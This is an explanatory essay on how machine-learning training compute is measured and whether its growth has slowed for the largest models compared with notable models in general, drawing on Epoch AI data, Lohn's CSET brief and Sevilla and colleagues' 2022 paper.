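# Is training compute still growing for all machine-learning models, or only for the largest?

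## Where the question comes from and how training compute is measured

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers track it because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because it is easier to quantify than the quality of data or ideas. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) traces its growth from about 30,000 operations in 1952 to nearly 10²⁴ (a one followed by 24 zeros) for the largest models of early 2022. But most published growth rates describe either the largest models or models chosen for their importance, and researchers know much less about the rest.

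In *Scaling AI* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn found that growth in compute had slowed for the largest models. He wrote that the trend for all models might be "growing more smoothly, albeit at a lower total magnitude", but that this was hard to test without a dataset representative of all models, which he did not have. His chart showed only models that used at least a tenth of the compute of the previous record holder.

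Lohn did not explain what he meant by "more smoothly." He had just fitted the largest models with a kinked trend, in which compute grows at one constant rate up to a date and at another constant rate after it, so the natural reading is growth at a single steady rate. But a trend can also slow smoothly, with a growth rate that falls a little each year while compute keeps rising. Both are worth testing, because they are hard to tell apart over three or four years but can end up orders of magnitude apart over fifteen. The "lower total magnitude" reflects the fact that a typical model uses far less compute than the largest. This puts the whole trend at a lower level but doesn't determine how steep it is.

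Like nearly everyone who publishes a compute trend, Lohn took his data from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centres. The 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues presents an early version of Epoch AI's model database, with 123 systems. Our World in Data's widely seen chart, *Computation used to train notable AI models*, uses the current version. The exceptions are mostly older, such as a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, published by OpenAI, which Sevilla and colleagues say used 15 systems. Because most publishers use the same database, similar growth rates from different publishers are weak confirmation of one another. The current database lists 3,731 models and gives a training-compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%.

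### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second.) Much of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of a multiplication followed immediately by an addition. Some software counts the pair as one operation, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods section of its documentation, counts it as two.

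Some developers publish a model's total training compute. When they don't, researchers mostly estimate it from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it.

The design-based estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it processes in training. The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model computes its prediction, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* divides it into two calculations for each layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the signal passed back to the previous layer. Each takes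 about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP.

This rule of thumb applies to dense language models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so only those count. Convolutional image models reuse each parameter many times, so for them one has to count connections instead of parameters.

The hardware-based estimate needs no knowledge of the model's design:

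training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak chip speed × utilisation

Chip-hours are the number of chips times the hours each one ran, and the factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI estimates that it is usually 30–50% for large runs on many chips.

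Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, is one of the few recent models with enough published detail to try both. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, gave it 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion training tokens and 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Epoch AI works the example through, with an assumed utilisation of 40%:

- From the design: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
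- From the hardware: 1,720,320 × 3,600 × (311.84 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

The two estimates differ by about 9%. Their agreement depends partly on the choice of 40% utilisation, since any value from 30% to 50% would have been defensible and would put the hardware estimate between 5.8 and 9.7 × 10²³. A better check is to calculate utilisation instead of assuming it, by dividing the design-based estimate by the chips' theoretical peak output over the reported chip-hours. Touvron and colleagues also reported chip-hours for the three smaller Llama 2 models, and utilisation for all four sizes is between 35% and 43%, well within the usual range.

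Regulators use the same two methods. The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, and the trade publication PPC Land reports that the Commission asks for accuracy within 30%.

Most models are less well documented than Llama 2. When Sevilla and colleagues applied both methods to a handful of papers, the results differed by up to about a factor of two. The uncertainty can be larger for small models. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for one week on a single chip. Its developers did not report the number format they used, and because chips run much faster in some formats than in others, that omission alone could change the estimate fourfold. Utilisation is also less certain outside the big laboratories. Epoch AI once asked a few PhD students how they tuned their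 training runs for speed, and most of them hardly did: "I press the train button and wait". This matters for a question about all models because many of them are trained by people like those students.

Secrecy makes training compute hard to estimate for the largest models. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. When even such reports are missing, its researchers may infer compute by comparing a model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute they know. They label each record by confidence. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one, each with 90% probability.

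Errors of this size harm an estimate of the growth rate less than they might seem to. If every estimate is too low by the same factor, the trend line sits lower but its slope does not change. Random errors make the slope less certain without biasing it in either direction. Errors that drift over time do bias the slope. For example, if estimates were accurate at the start of a decade but too low by a factor of three at the end, perhaps because developers had grown more secretive, true growth of 4x a year would appear as about 3.6x.

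Nearly all these figures count only the final training run, so the "training compute" listed in a database is less than the total compute a project used. Developers often train a model several times to choose its settings, but papers seldom report those earlier runs, so Sevilla and colleagues left them out.

### Growth rates and logarithmic scales

Epoch AI estimates that the original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. Llama 2-70B took over 100,000 times as much. If the bar for Llama 2-70B were one metre high on an ordinary chart, the Transformer's bar would be shorter than the width of a human hair. Researchers therefore plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step upward is a tenfold increase, called an order of magnitude (OOM). On this scale, growth at a constant rate is a straight line, a sudden change of rate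 is a kink, and a gradual slowdown is a curve that keeps rising but becomes less steep.

Authors express the slope of that line in three different ways. Epoch AI usually gives the factor by which compute multiplies in a year. Sevilla and colleagues give OOM per year and the doubling time. If compute multiplies by g each year, then

OOM per year = log₁₀(g), and doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / log₁₀(g) ≈ 3.6 / (OOM per year).

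| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.15 | 24 months | about 6x |
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 9 months | about 100x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6 months | about 1,000x |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | about 3,100x |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 100,000x |

The top row is roughly Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Small differences in OOM a year compound, so trends of 0.6 and 0.7 OOM a year that start together are about a factor of three apart after five years. Rounding can therefore mislead. For their large-scale models, Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.4 OOM a year, which would be 2.5x a year if exact, and a doubling time of 9.9 months, which is 2.3x a year.

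### Fitting a line and testing for a bend

To find a growth rate, researchers take the logarithm of each model's compute, plot it against the release date and draw the straight line that comes closest to the points:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × time

"Closest" means that the line minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points. The slope b is the growth in OOM per year. Because the fit uses logarithms, a model ten times above the line counts as much as one ten times below it, and a very large model gets no extra weight for the compute it used. The line therefore follows the typical model in whichever dataset is used.

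Sevilla and colleagues and Epoch AI both use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. They draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the old one, so that some models appear more than once and others drop out, fit the line again, and repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of the slopes gives the interval. In each round, Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in those estimates. The interval doesn't account for models that nobody recorded, since the bootstrap only resamples the models in the table.

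Deciding whether growth has slowed takes one more tool. A kinked line will always fit at least as well as a straight one, because a straight line is just a kinked line whose two slopes are equal. The better fit alone therefore proves nothing. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets the improvement against the number of extra quantities that the analyst had to fit. For data like these it amounts to

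BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of models, S is the sum of squared distances from the line, k is the number of fitted quantities and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better. Take 100 models. A kink adds two quantities, its date and the second slope, and each adds ln(100) ≈ 4.6 to the score. The kinked line then wins only if it reduces S by about 9% or more. On the scale that Lohn used, a difference in BIC of 5 to 10 is strong evidence. His difference, in favour of the kink, was 32.

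However, a BIC comparison ranks only the shapes included in it. Lohn reported two, a straight line and a kinked one. Epoch AI's 2024 refit compared four: steady growth, a kink, a sudden jump, and hyperbolic growth, which keeps speeding up. Neither comparison included a smoothly slowing trend, although it adds only one term to a straight line (a subtracted multiple of time squared). A kink can beat a straight line by a wide margin on data that bend gradually, just because it was the only bend in the comparison.

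## What "the trend for all models" can mean

The growth rate for "all models" depends on which models an analyst counts and which single number represents them each year. In its 2024 refit, Epoch AI found that compute grew 4.1x a year for notable models, which meet its criteria for citations, performance, use or historical importance. Using the same database and the same 14 years, it found growth of 5.3x a year for models that were in the top 10 by compute when released.

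### Which models count

"All models" could refer to any of these populations:

- released models, which people outside the developer can download or use;
- completed training runs, whether or not anyone outside ever sees the result;
- completed runs that start from scratch, with random parameters instead of an existing model's;
- all training, including fine-tuned variants of existing models and experiments that failed.

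Definitions of "all models" can look similar but give different counts for a family of models. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size on two versions of the same text, one with near-duplicates removed, which makes 16 models. They trained all of these twice, for 32 completed runs. They also published 154 checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) for each of the 16 models, or 2,464 in total. One could defend counting Pythia as 1, 16, 32 or 2,464 models. The choice also affects the typical compute, since the largest size took 72,300 GPU-hours and the smallest 510. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the database normally includes the version of a family that used the most compute, and includes other versions only if they are notable in their own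 right.

Fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on new data, also complicate a trend for all models. Developers share them in huge numbers on Hugging Face, the main platform for downloadable models, which hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 according to *modelDNA* (2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees of models on the platform. One tree starts with an IBM language model that has 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct descendants, five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations, which are copies with the parameters rounded to fewer bits. Quantizing a model often takes no training. A copy made without training has zero training compute of its own, and a log-linear fit can't include it because zero has no logarithm.

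Suppose a thousand people each fine-tune Llama 2-70B on 10 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each fine-tune takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and all thousand together take half a percent of the 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the base model. Counting only each model's own training, the median of the 1,001 models is 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But Epoch AI includes any pretrained base model in a model's training compute and records the fine-tuning separately. That convention puts all 1,001 models at about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which raises the median 200,000-fold, and adding them up would count Meta's original training run 1,001 times. Including the base model's compute is useful for judging what a model can do, but it is a bad measure of how much compute the model's developer used.

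Adapters make little difference to this. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) defines them as small trainable modules added to a frozen base model. Because the frozen parameters need no updates, training skips one of the two backward calculations and takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

Counting only runs from scratch excludes the thousand fine-tunes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar rule and counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But it is hard to tell which models are derivatives. Horwitz and colleagues, cited in *modelDNA*, found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Some of those were trained from scratch, while others have a parent that the uploader didn't list.

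A hyperparameter search is harder still, because every run in it can start from scratch. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the size of each update to the parameters. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models from scratch to find a rule for choosing two of these settings. They trained 120 of the models at the same size and on the same amount of data. The search took nearly a million GPU-hours, or about 270 per model. A count of every run would include about as many models from this one paper as there are in the whole database described in Epoch AI's *Records*, which has 3,731 entries covering seventy years.

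Smaller projects can also dominate the count. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports over 450 runs that took an estimated 3,000 GPU-hours in total, an average of less than seven each. These runs outnumber the four Llama 2 models by more than a hundred to one, although the largest Llama 2 model alone took 1.7 million GPU-hours.

The same three cases give very different counts under different definitions:

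| Population | Pythia | One base model and 1,000 fine-tunes | Search by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | 16 | 1,001 | up to 3,700 |
| Completed runs | 32 | 1,001 | 3,700 |
| Completed runs from scratch | 32 | 1 | 3,700 |
| Largest from-scratch run of each project | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "up to" is there because Li and colleagues planned to publish their checkpoints gradually, so their search could add thousands of "released models" without anyone training anything new. Release is also a loose criterion because it includes many models that few people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) excluded Hugging Face models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left only 851,000 of 1.88 million models but 97.6% of downloads.

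Failed experiments fit none of the rows. A run that crashes still uses chips, so it belongs in a tally of compute spent, but it seems odd to include it in a trend for models because it produces no model.

### Which number stands for them

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, all on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the family, calculates the compute for each size, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists all eight figures. From them one can work out every statistic that might go into a trend:

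| Statistic | Definition | GPT-3 family (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Record | the largest model | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Top N | the N largest models (here the geometric mean of the top 3) | 4.4 × 10²² |
| Upper percentile | the level that a fixed share of models fall below (here 75%) | 1.5 × 10²² |
| Median | the middle model | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| Geometric mean | 10 raised to the average logarithm | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
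| Arithmetic mean | the total divided by the number of models | 4.5 × 10²² |
| Total | the sum over all models | 3.6 × 10²³ |

A log-linear fit tracks the geometric mean, which is close to the median here. The arithmetic mean is about 12 times the median, and seven of the eight models fall below that mean. The largest model accounts for 88% of the total, so a trend in the total would mostly reflect the largest model. The largest model's share is smaller across a whole year of models. In its middle scenario for the future, Epoch AI projects that total training compute for notable models will be about five times that of the largest run.

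Record-setting models are easy to identify, but Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to them because outliers are likely to dominate. Using the top 10 models instead only partly solves this problem. When Epoch AI left out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, its estimate of top-10 growth since 2018 rose from 3.3x to 4.2x a year. Lohn's cut-off, a tenth of the previous record, is also sensitive to outliers. If one run used 100 times the old record, the cut-off would rise to ten times the old record, and his chart would exclude ordinary large models until they reached that level.

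The statistics can also move in opposite directions. Imagine five developers who train one model each in year 1. In year 2 each of them uses four times as much compute as before, and four newcomers each train a small model. In units of 10²⁰ FLOP:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1; 10; 100; 1,000; 10,000 | 1; 1; 1; 1; 4; 40; 400; 4,000; 40,000 | |
| Record | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4x |
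| Top 3 (geometric mean) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4x |
| 75th percentile | 1,000 | 400 | 0.4x |
| Median | 100 | 4 | 0.04x |
| Geometric mean | 100 | 28 | 0.28x |
| Arithmetic mean | 2,222 | 4,939 | 2.2x |
| Total | 11,111 | 44,448 | 4x |

Record training compute quadruples, while the median falls by a factor of 25 and even the 75th percentile falls, although nobody used less compute. Anyone who reported only the median would conclude that training compute was falling sharply.

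A gradual rise in the share of small models can lower the measured growth rate unnoticed. Suppose large and small models both grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and the small ones use 3 OOM less compute. If the share of small models rises from 50% to 70% over four years, the geometric mean ends 0.6 OOM lower than it would have with a constant share. Measured growth is then 0.45 OOM a year instead of 0.6, or 2.8x instead of 4x.

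### More models, bigger records

The number of models affects the record even when newcomers resemble everyone else, for the same reason that the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. Suppose that the logarithm of compute follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, so that about two thirds of models lie within a factor of 32 of the typical one. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how many standard deviations above the average the largest of n draws should lie:

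expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This comes to 2.50 standard deviations for 100 models and 3.24 for 1,000. The difference of 0.74, times 1.5 OOM per standard deviation, is 1.1 OOM. Going from 100 to 1,000 models therefore raises the expected record roughly 13-fold, even if the typical model doesn't change.

Growth in the number of models affects the top 10 even more. The top 10 starts at the 90th percentile among 100 models and at the 99th among 1,000, so on the same bell curve, the compute needed to enter it rises by about 1.6 OOM, or 37x. A fixed percentile avoids this effect, but the influx of small models in the table above still affects it.

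The growing number of models probably explains little of the growth at the top. According to Epoch AI, the number of notable models with compute estimates has grown by about 18% a year since 2010, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes 14 years. The 1.1 OOM gain from a tenfold increase therefore amounts to 0.08 OOM a year, compared with about 0.7 for a trend of 5x a year. The bell curve also overstates the effect because it treats a record as a lucky draw. In practice, someone has to pay for a record training run, and a thousand more students with one chip each would not produce a model on the scale of GPT-4.

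Chance does make single records noisy. By a second formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues, the training compute of the largest of 100 such models would typically vary by 0.64 OOM (a factor of about 4) from one sample to the next, while their geometric mean would vary by only 0.15 OOM (a factor of 1.4).

### Rising, slowing and falling

People who say that scaling "has slowed" can mean that compute's growth rate is falling or that compute itself is falling. If the records in four successive years are 1, 5, 20 and 60 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the growth rate falls from 5x to 4x to 3x a year, but compute still rises every year, and by a larger amount each time.

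Lohn argued that compute was growing more slowly, though still growing. He cited the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models as an example, which lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Longer gaps alone are poor evidence of a slowdown, because compute can also increase more from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 64 times as much as GPT-3. Over the roughly 1,000 days between them, that is growth of about 4.5x a year, slightly above the long-run rate for notable models.

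With C for compute and t for years since the start, the three trend shapes are:

Constant: log₁₀ C = a + bt

Kinked: log₁₀ C = a + bt up to year k, and a + bk + d(t − k) after it

Smoothly slowing: log₁₀ C = a + bt − ct²/2

Here a is the starting level, b is the initial growth in OOM a year, and d is the growth after the kink. In the last formula, c is the amount by which growth falls each year, so growth at time t is b − ct. Compute rises as long as b − ct is positive, its growth rate falls if c is positive, and growth stops at t = b/c. For example, with b = 0.6 and c = 0.04, compute grows at 4x a year at the start and 2.5x a year after five years, and stops growing after 15 years. The curve then turns down, but only because of the formula's shape, which is no reason to expect developers to cut back. A forecaster who expects a plateau should therefore stop using the formula at that point.

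### The version that fits Lohn's question

The fairest test of Lohn's suggestion removes his size cut-off and changes as little else as possible. His data mostly had one entry per family and counted only final training runs, and he fitted his lines to logarithms. The closest match is therefore the geometric mean of compute across models trained from scratch, published or not, counting each project once, at its largest size. The median is a useful check because a few extreme or badly estimated models barely change it.

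This choice keeps the effect of newcomers in the trend. If more people start training small models, the typical model becomes smaller, and a trend for all models should reflect that. Whether individual developers are scaling up is a separate question, which requires following the same developers over time.

Other choices suit other purposes. An estimate of the total computing power used for training should include fine-tunes and failed runs. That total is still less than the capacity of all AI chips, because the chips also run finished models. For a regulator setting a compute threshold, the models trained with the most compute matter most, and the median hardly matters. Someone studying what the public can use would count released models, including fine-tunes, and perhaps weight them by downloads.

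## What the records of notable models show: the largest against the rest

Published compute trends cover only notable models, so they answer just one part of Lohn's question, which is whether training compute grew at a different rate for the largest notable models than for the other notable ones. Researchers have disagreed about that since 2018. The studies from before 2025 are out of date because their data don't include the largest known training runs. They still matter because two Go-playing programs caused much of the disagreement and still affect how people read the trend.

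### A boom and a stall, 2018–2021

Amodei and Hernandez reported in 2018 that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to their dataset and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues recount his argument that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind trained in 2017.

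Both results depend on DeepMind's Go programs. These unusually large models came near the end of the 2018 series, which made its trend steeper. Lyzhov's comparison started from one of them, which makes later growth look flat.

Sevilla and colleagues had 31 models from roughly the same years, and compute for those doubled every 3.7 months, so the 3.4-month figure was not just an accident of a small sample. From the end of 2017 to early 2022, compute doubled every 4.5 months. A single line through the whole period gives 5.7 months, which is slower than either part, because the line for the earlier years ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, while the line for the later years starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹. That twentyfold drop comes from splitting the data right after a cluster of very large DeepMind systems, not from a real fall in typical compute. With a few dozen scattered points, a slope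 over four or five years depends heavily on where the analyst splits the data.

### Two trends instead of one, 2022

Sevilla and colleagues proposed that the earlier studies had mixed two kinds of model. Most models continued on the old trend, while from late 2015 a few companies began training much larger ones. To separate them, they gave each model a Z-score:

z = (log₁₀ C − average) / standard deviation

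A model's score is the number of standard deviations by which log₁₀ C, where C is its training compute, exceeds the average for models published at around the same time. Models that scored 0.76 or more were classed as large-scale, and the rest as regular-scale. If the scores followed a bell curve, 22% of models would be large-scale. In the data for 2016 to 2022, 19 of 79 models (24%) were.

The 0.76 threshold has no theoretical basis. Sevilla and colleagues judged from the chart which models seemed to form a separate group, then picked a threshold that reproduced that grouping. They removed models with unusually low compute in the same way. They disclosed this and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

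Training compute doubled every 5.7 months for regular-scale models (4.3x a year) and every 9.9 months for large-scale models (2.3x a year). So the best available estimate in 2022 was that compute was growing more slowly for the largest models than for the rest, which is part of what Lohn suggested a year later. The evidence was weak, because the main fit included only 16 large-scale models and the 95% intervals for the doubling times overlap (4.3 to 9.0 months for regular-scale models and 7.7 to 17.1 for large-scale ones). Sevilla and colleagues said that the difference might be noise.

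The exact threshold has only a modest effect on the estimated doubling times. Lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 increased the doubling time for large-scale models from 2016 on from 10.3 to 11.6 months, and for regular-scale models from 6.0 to 6.7 months. But this tests only where to draw the line, not whether there are two groups at all.

There is also reason to doubt that this difference in growth rates could last. The fitted trends put large-scale models at about 1,300 times the compute of regular-scale ones in 2016, but only 30 times by early 2022. If both trends had continued, they would have met in about 2027. That is impossible, because large-scale models are by definition far above average. Slower growth among large-scale models can therefore only be temporary, unless the rest slow down too.

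Sevilla and colleagues listed four possible causes of slower compute growth among the largest models: the chip shortage of 2020–22, the engineering difficulty of training one model on very many chips, budget limits, and large models that companies had not disclosed. A chip shortage is temporary, but budget limits may last. If companies had left large models undisclosed, growth would have slowed less than the records suggest.

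### Lohn's kink and the AlphaGo systems, 2023–2024

Lohn instead counted a model among the largest if it used more than a tenth of the previous record's compute. Among these models, training compute grew more slowly after about 2017, and a line with a change in slope fitted the data far better than a straight one (a BIC difference of 32).

He attributed the slowdown to cost. Using OpenAI's results, he calculated that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the success rate of programming attempts from about 64% to 74%, and that even a trillion-dollar model would reach only about 91%. He thought companies were becoming more reluctant to increase their spending, and that probably nobody could train a model large enough to return to the trend of the 2010s.

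Lohn used the November 2023 version of Epoch AI's database, which contained very high figures for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes the pair as the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any model before them. Their figures raised Lohn's cut-off above 10²² FLOP, which excluded GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained with about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The two Go programs therefore made the line steeper before the kink and affected which models were included after it.

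In its 2024 refit, Epoch AI tested how much they mattered by fitting the top 10 models with and without them:

| | With both AlphaGo systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a kinked line over a straight one (BIC) | 38 | 21 |
| Recent growth, kinked line | 3.3x a year | 4.2x a year |
| Recent growth, line with a sudden jump | 4.4x a year | 4.8x a year |

A trend line with a bend fits better than a straight one with or without the two AlphaGo systems, so the slowdown does not depend on those unusual programs. The size of the slowdown is less certain, because estimates of recent frontier growth range from 3.3x to 4.8x a year depending on whether the fit includes them and whether it allows a jump. The date is also uncertain. Without the AlphaGo systems, the best-fitting bend falls in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI's summary estimate is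 4.2x a year after 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x.

The AlphaGo figures have since changed. Epoch AI's later table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master 3.4 × 10²⁰. Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implies about 2 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero, roughly 300 times the new figure. The new estimate may count only the compute used to update AlphaGo Zero's parameters and leave out the games it played against itself to learn, which took most of the compute. If the new figures are right, neither system set a record. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, had used more compute in January 2016, and Google's translation system GNMT used still more that September.

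One can use the later table for a rough check on whether the slowdown survives this correction, by following the record from one landmark to the next:

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to September 2016 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ (a Google language model) | 6.6 × 10²¹ (GNMT) | 8.4x |
| September 2016 to May 2020 | 6.6 × 10²¹ (GNMT) | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 2.9x |
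| May 2020 to July 2025 | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 4.2x |

Individual records are noisy, but the slowdown would still appear if one of them were wrong by a factor of four. That error would change the rate in the top two rows by a factor of only about 1.5, less than the drop from 8.4x. The apparent recovery after 2020 is less certain, since the same error could raise 2.9x to 4.2x. Still, if diminishing returns were gradually discouraging companies, we would expect growth to have kept falling after the kink, and the table shows no sign of that.

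The slowdown in training compute growth began before 2020, too early for the chip shortage to explain it. Epoch AI tentatively suggests an explanation that fits better. In the early 2010s, researchers ran experiments that were small for the hardware available, so they could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth fell to the rate at which companies could build and pay for them.

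Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown by 4.2x a year since 2018. The number of chips in a training run grew by 1.7x a year, the length of the run by 1.5x and the speed of each chip by 1.4x. (These multiply to a bit less than 4.2x because developers disclose different details for different models.) Faster chips alone would have doubled training compute about every two years. The rest of the growth came from developers using more chips for longer, which depends on how much they are willing to spend.

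### Notable models as a whole

Epoch AI found no comparable slowdown when it fitted all notable models. Its estimates, with 90% intervals, were:

| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6x) |
| All notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x (1.5–11.8x) |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7x) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2x) |
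| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3x) |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x (2.5–10.2x) |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x (3.8–6.1x) |
| Meta AI's top models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x (4.8–10.1x) |

For all notable models, a kinked line scored 6 points worse than a straight one. The kinked line also bent upwards, with growth rising to 5.6x a year from the end of 2018. The evidence for a straight line is not firm, because the kinked line scored better in 42% of the bootstrap samples. Epoch AI concluded that no alternative was robustly better than steady growth, but it had not tested a smoothly slowing trend.

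This is the closest the published record comes to supporting Lohn's suggestion. Growth in training compute slowed for the largest models but did not visibly slow for the broader group. By the early 2020s the two were growing at nearly the same rate, 4.2x and 4.1x, so their growth rates differed mostly before 2018. But the broader group is itself a selection of important models, and it includes the frontier ones.

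The result also depends heavily on how "largest" is defined. When Epoch AI applied the old Z-score threshold to its 2024 data, it found that the large-scale models this selected had grown by 3.7x a year since 2010, compared with 5.3x for the top 10. By these figures, the top 10 grew faster than notable models as a whole and the large-scale models grew more slowly, over the same years and in the same data. The choice of N in "top N" makes little difference, with every value from 5 to 20 giving growth of between 5.15x and 5.44x a year.

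Of these fits, only the one for notable models since February 2022 directly addresses whether growth has slowed recently, and its interval is too wide to settle the question. Over those 27 months, compute would have multiplied by 2.5 at the low end of the interval (1.5x a year) and by about 260 at the high end (11.8x a year). The data were therefore consistent with both a sharp slowdown and a sharp acceleration. The narrow interval around 4.1x a year doesn't rule out a recent slowdown, because it describes average growth over 14 years.

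Epoch AI also found that growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 leads to roughly the compute of GPT-4. But anyone using only data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between 3.2x a year (all notable models) and 6.9x (the top 10). After three years, projections at those two rates differ by a factor of about 10.

### Language models catching up

Training compute grew more than twice as fast for notable language models as for notable models in general. Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting well below the frontier and growing quickly until they reached it. Among only the top 10 language models, it found that growth slowed to about 5x a year around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. Allowing a sudden jump in the trend line instead of a kink gives 6.7x a year, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain here too.

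If this is right, the training compute of a group of models can grow much faster than the frontier's for several years and then slow down, even if developers are still as interested in scaling as before. Fast growth in any study of smaller models may therefore only reflect a low starting point.

Epoch AI's later table lowers the compute estimates for the AlphaGo systems, which makes GNMT, a language model, the largest model of 2016, four years before GPT-3. But the typical language model was still small. The median one from 2018 in that table took about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used by the largest model of that year. Many of these language models came from university groups that tested new designs on small standard collections of text. Part of the 9.5x annual growth must therefore come from large commercial models replacing small academic ones among the notable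 language models.

### The record since 2025

Epoch AI's later fit, on 428 notable models up to September 2025, gives growth of 4.7x a year since 2010 (90% interval 4.3x to 5.2x). That is higher than the 2024 estimate of 4.1x, although the intervals overlap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, reports growth of 5x a year since 2020 for the top 5 language models. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for frontier language models. Taken at face value, neither series has slowed.

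The growth rate for notable models has probably risen partly because of which models get recorded. In the table used for the fit, median training compute rose 44-fold, from 7 × 10²² FLOP in 2023 to 3 × 10²⁴ in 2024. This overstates how fast developers scaled up, because small models nearly disappeared from the list. The number of models trained with less than 10²² FLOP fell from 24 of 64 in 2023 to 4 of 54 in 2024, probably because recent small models have not had time to collect the 1,000 citations that would make them notable.

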